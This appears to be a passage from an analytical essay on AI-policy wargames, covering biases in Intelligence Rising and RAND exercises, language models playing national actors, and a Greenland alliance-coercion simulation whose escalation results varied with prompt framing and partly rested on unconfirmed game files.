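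Intelligence Rising has a different bias. At least 21 of its games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and five were at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI risk. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory of the other 26. They acknowledge most of these problems.

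More exercises are now taking place outside the United States, including the three European ones and a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office helped host in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on the Canadian exercise. These exercises may show whether officials who expect to depend on someone else's AI choose differently.

The scripts also influence which partners players choose. Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese plan to win the race, while Robot Insurgency ends with an AI that threatens everyone. Players are unlikely to be equally keen to work with China in both. A count of how often they chose cooperation across all of RAND's scenarios would therefore reflect the way the scenarios were written as much as the players' own preferences.

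Because players don't lose a city or an election if an exercise goes badly, they may attack more readily than a real government would, especially near the end, when they won't have to live with the consequences. They may also be less cautious than real developers. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, whereas no Intelligence Rising team was willing to delay at the last step, though OpenAI wasn't about to deploy an AI that would transform the world.

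The exercises are a more reliable guide to which options people think of, and what they need to know before choosing, than to how often governments would choose each one. RAND uses them mainly to learn about those options and information needs. Smith and colleagues list the questions players asked and the capabilities they wanted, and leave judgments about the best policy until there are enough runs to compare.

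### Language models in the players' seats

Using AI players allows more runs of an exercise and may provide a better opponent. In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington in a cyber exercise against an AI agent playing Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may draw on that record better than any American player, but Chinese leaders could still do something new in a race over AGI.

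*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, points out that models could play thousands of games and test how well alliance commitments hold up. But researchers would first need to know where the models' reasoning matches that of human strategists.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated a dispute inside an alliance, in which Washington sought control of Greenland. Eight AI models from American, Chinese and European developers played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, ranging from a cooperative offer to a threat to leave the alliance.

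Adl and Williams treat NATO's response as a trust dilemma with many players. Suppose resisting the United States imposes a total burden of 12, shared equally among the allies who take part, and each of them values taking part at 3. An ally that resists alone loses 9. It gains only if at least four others join, because its share of the burden is then 2.4 or less. So the allies could all dislike the pressure and still do nothing. Countries that wanted to jointly resist an American demand over chips or models would face the same problem.

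The models' behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the situation. These are the results for games in English:

| What the prompt emphasised | Share of actions that were escalatory |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 10.7% |
| Possible American coercion | 28.6% |
| International law and Greenland's right to self-determination | 10.9% |

All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of coercion, Kimi K2.6 the most and Claude Opus 4.7 the least. Prompts that cast Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation from 22.2% to 16.1%, although Adl and Williams had expected them to increase it. The United States got concessions without coercing anyone in only 1.9% of the games they analysed for this outcome. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved it most often, by dealing with Denmark rather than Greenland.

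Adl and Williams could confirm only 2,185 of the study's 3,615 game files as coming from real models. A program that imitated model responses seems to have produced 1,160, and the remaining 270 are uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real, so the study provides almost no reliable evidence about the effect of language. About 15% of the English games are also fake or uncertain. If these are spread evenly across the prompts, they could not have created the whole effect of the coercion prompt. Even in the worst case, the real games would show about 16% escalation with that prompt and at most 13% without it, a much smaller difference than the published one.

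The results are evidence about language models, and do not show that Denmark would resist or that NATO would hold together. They still matter for alliances because armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. If an ally's officials asked a model how to answer an ultimatum from Washington, the advice might depend on which model they had bought and whether they stressed the threat or the law in their briefing.
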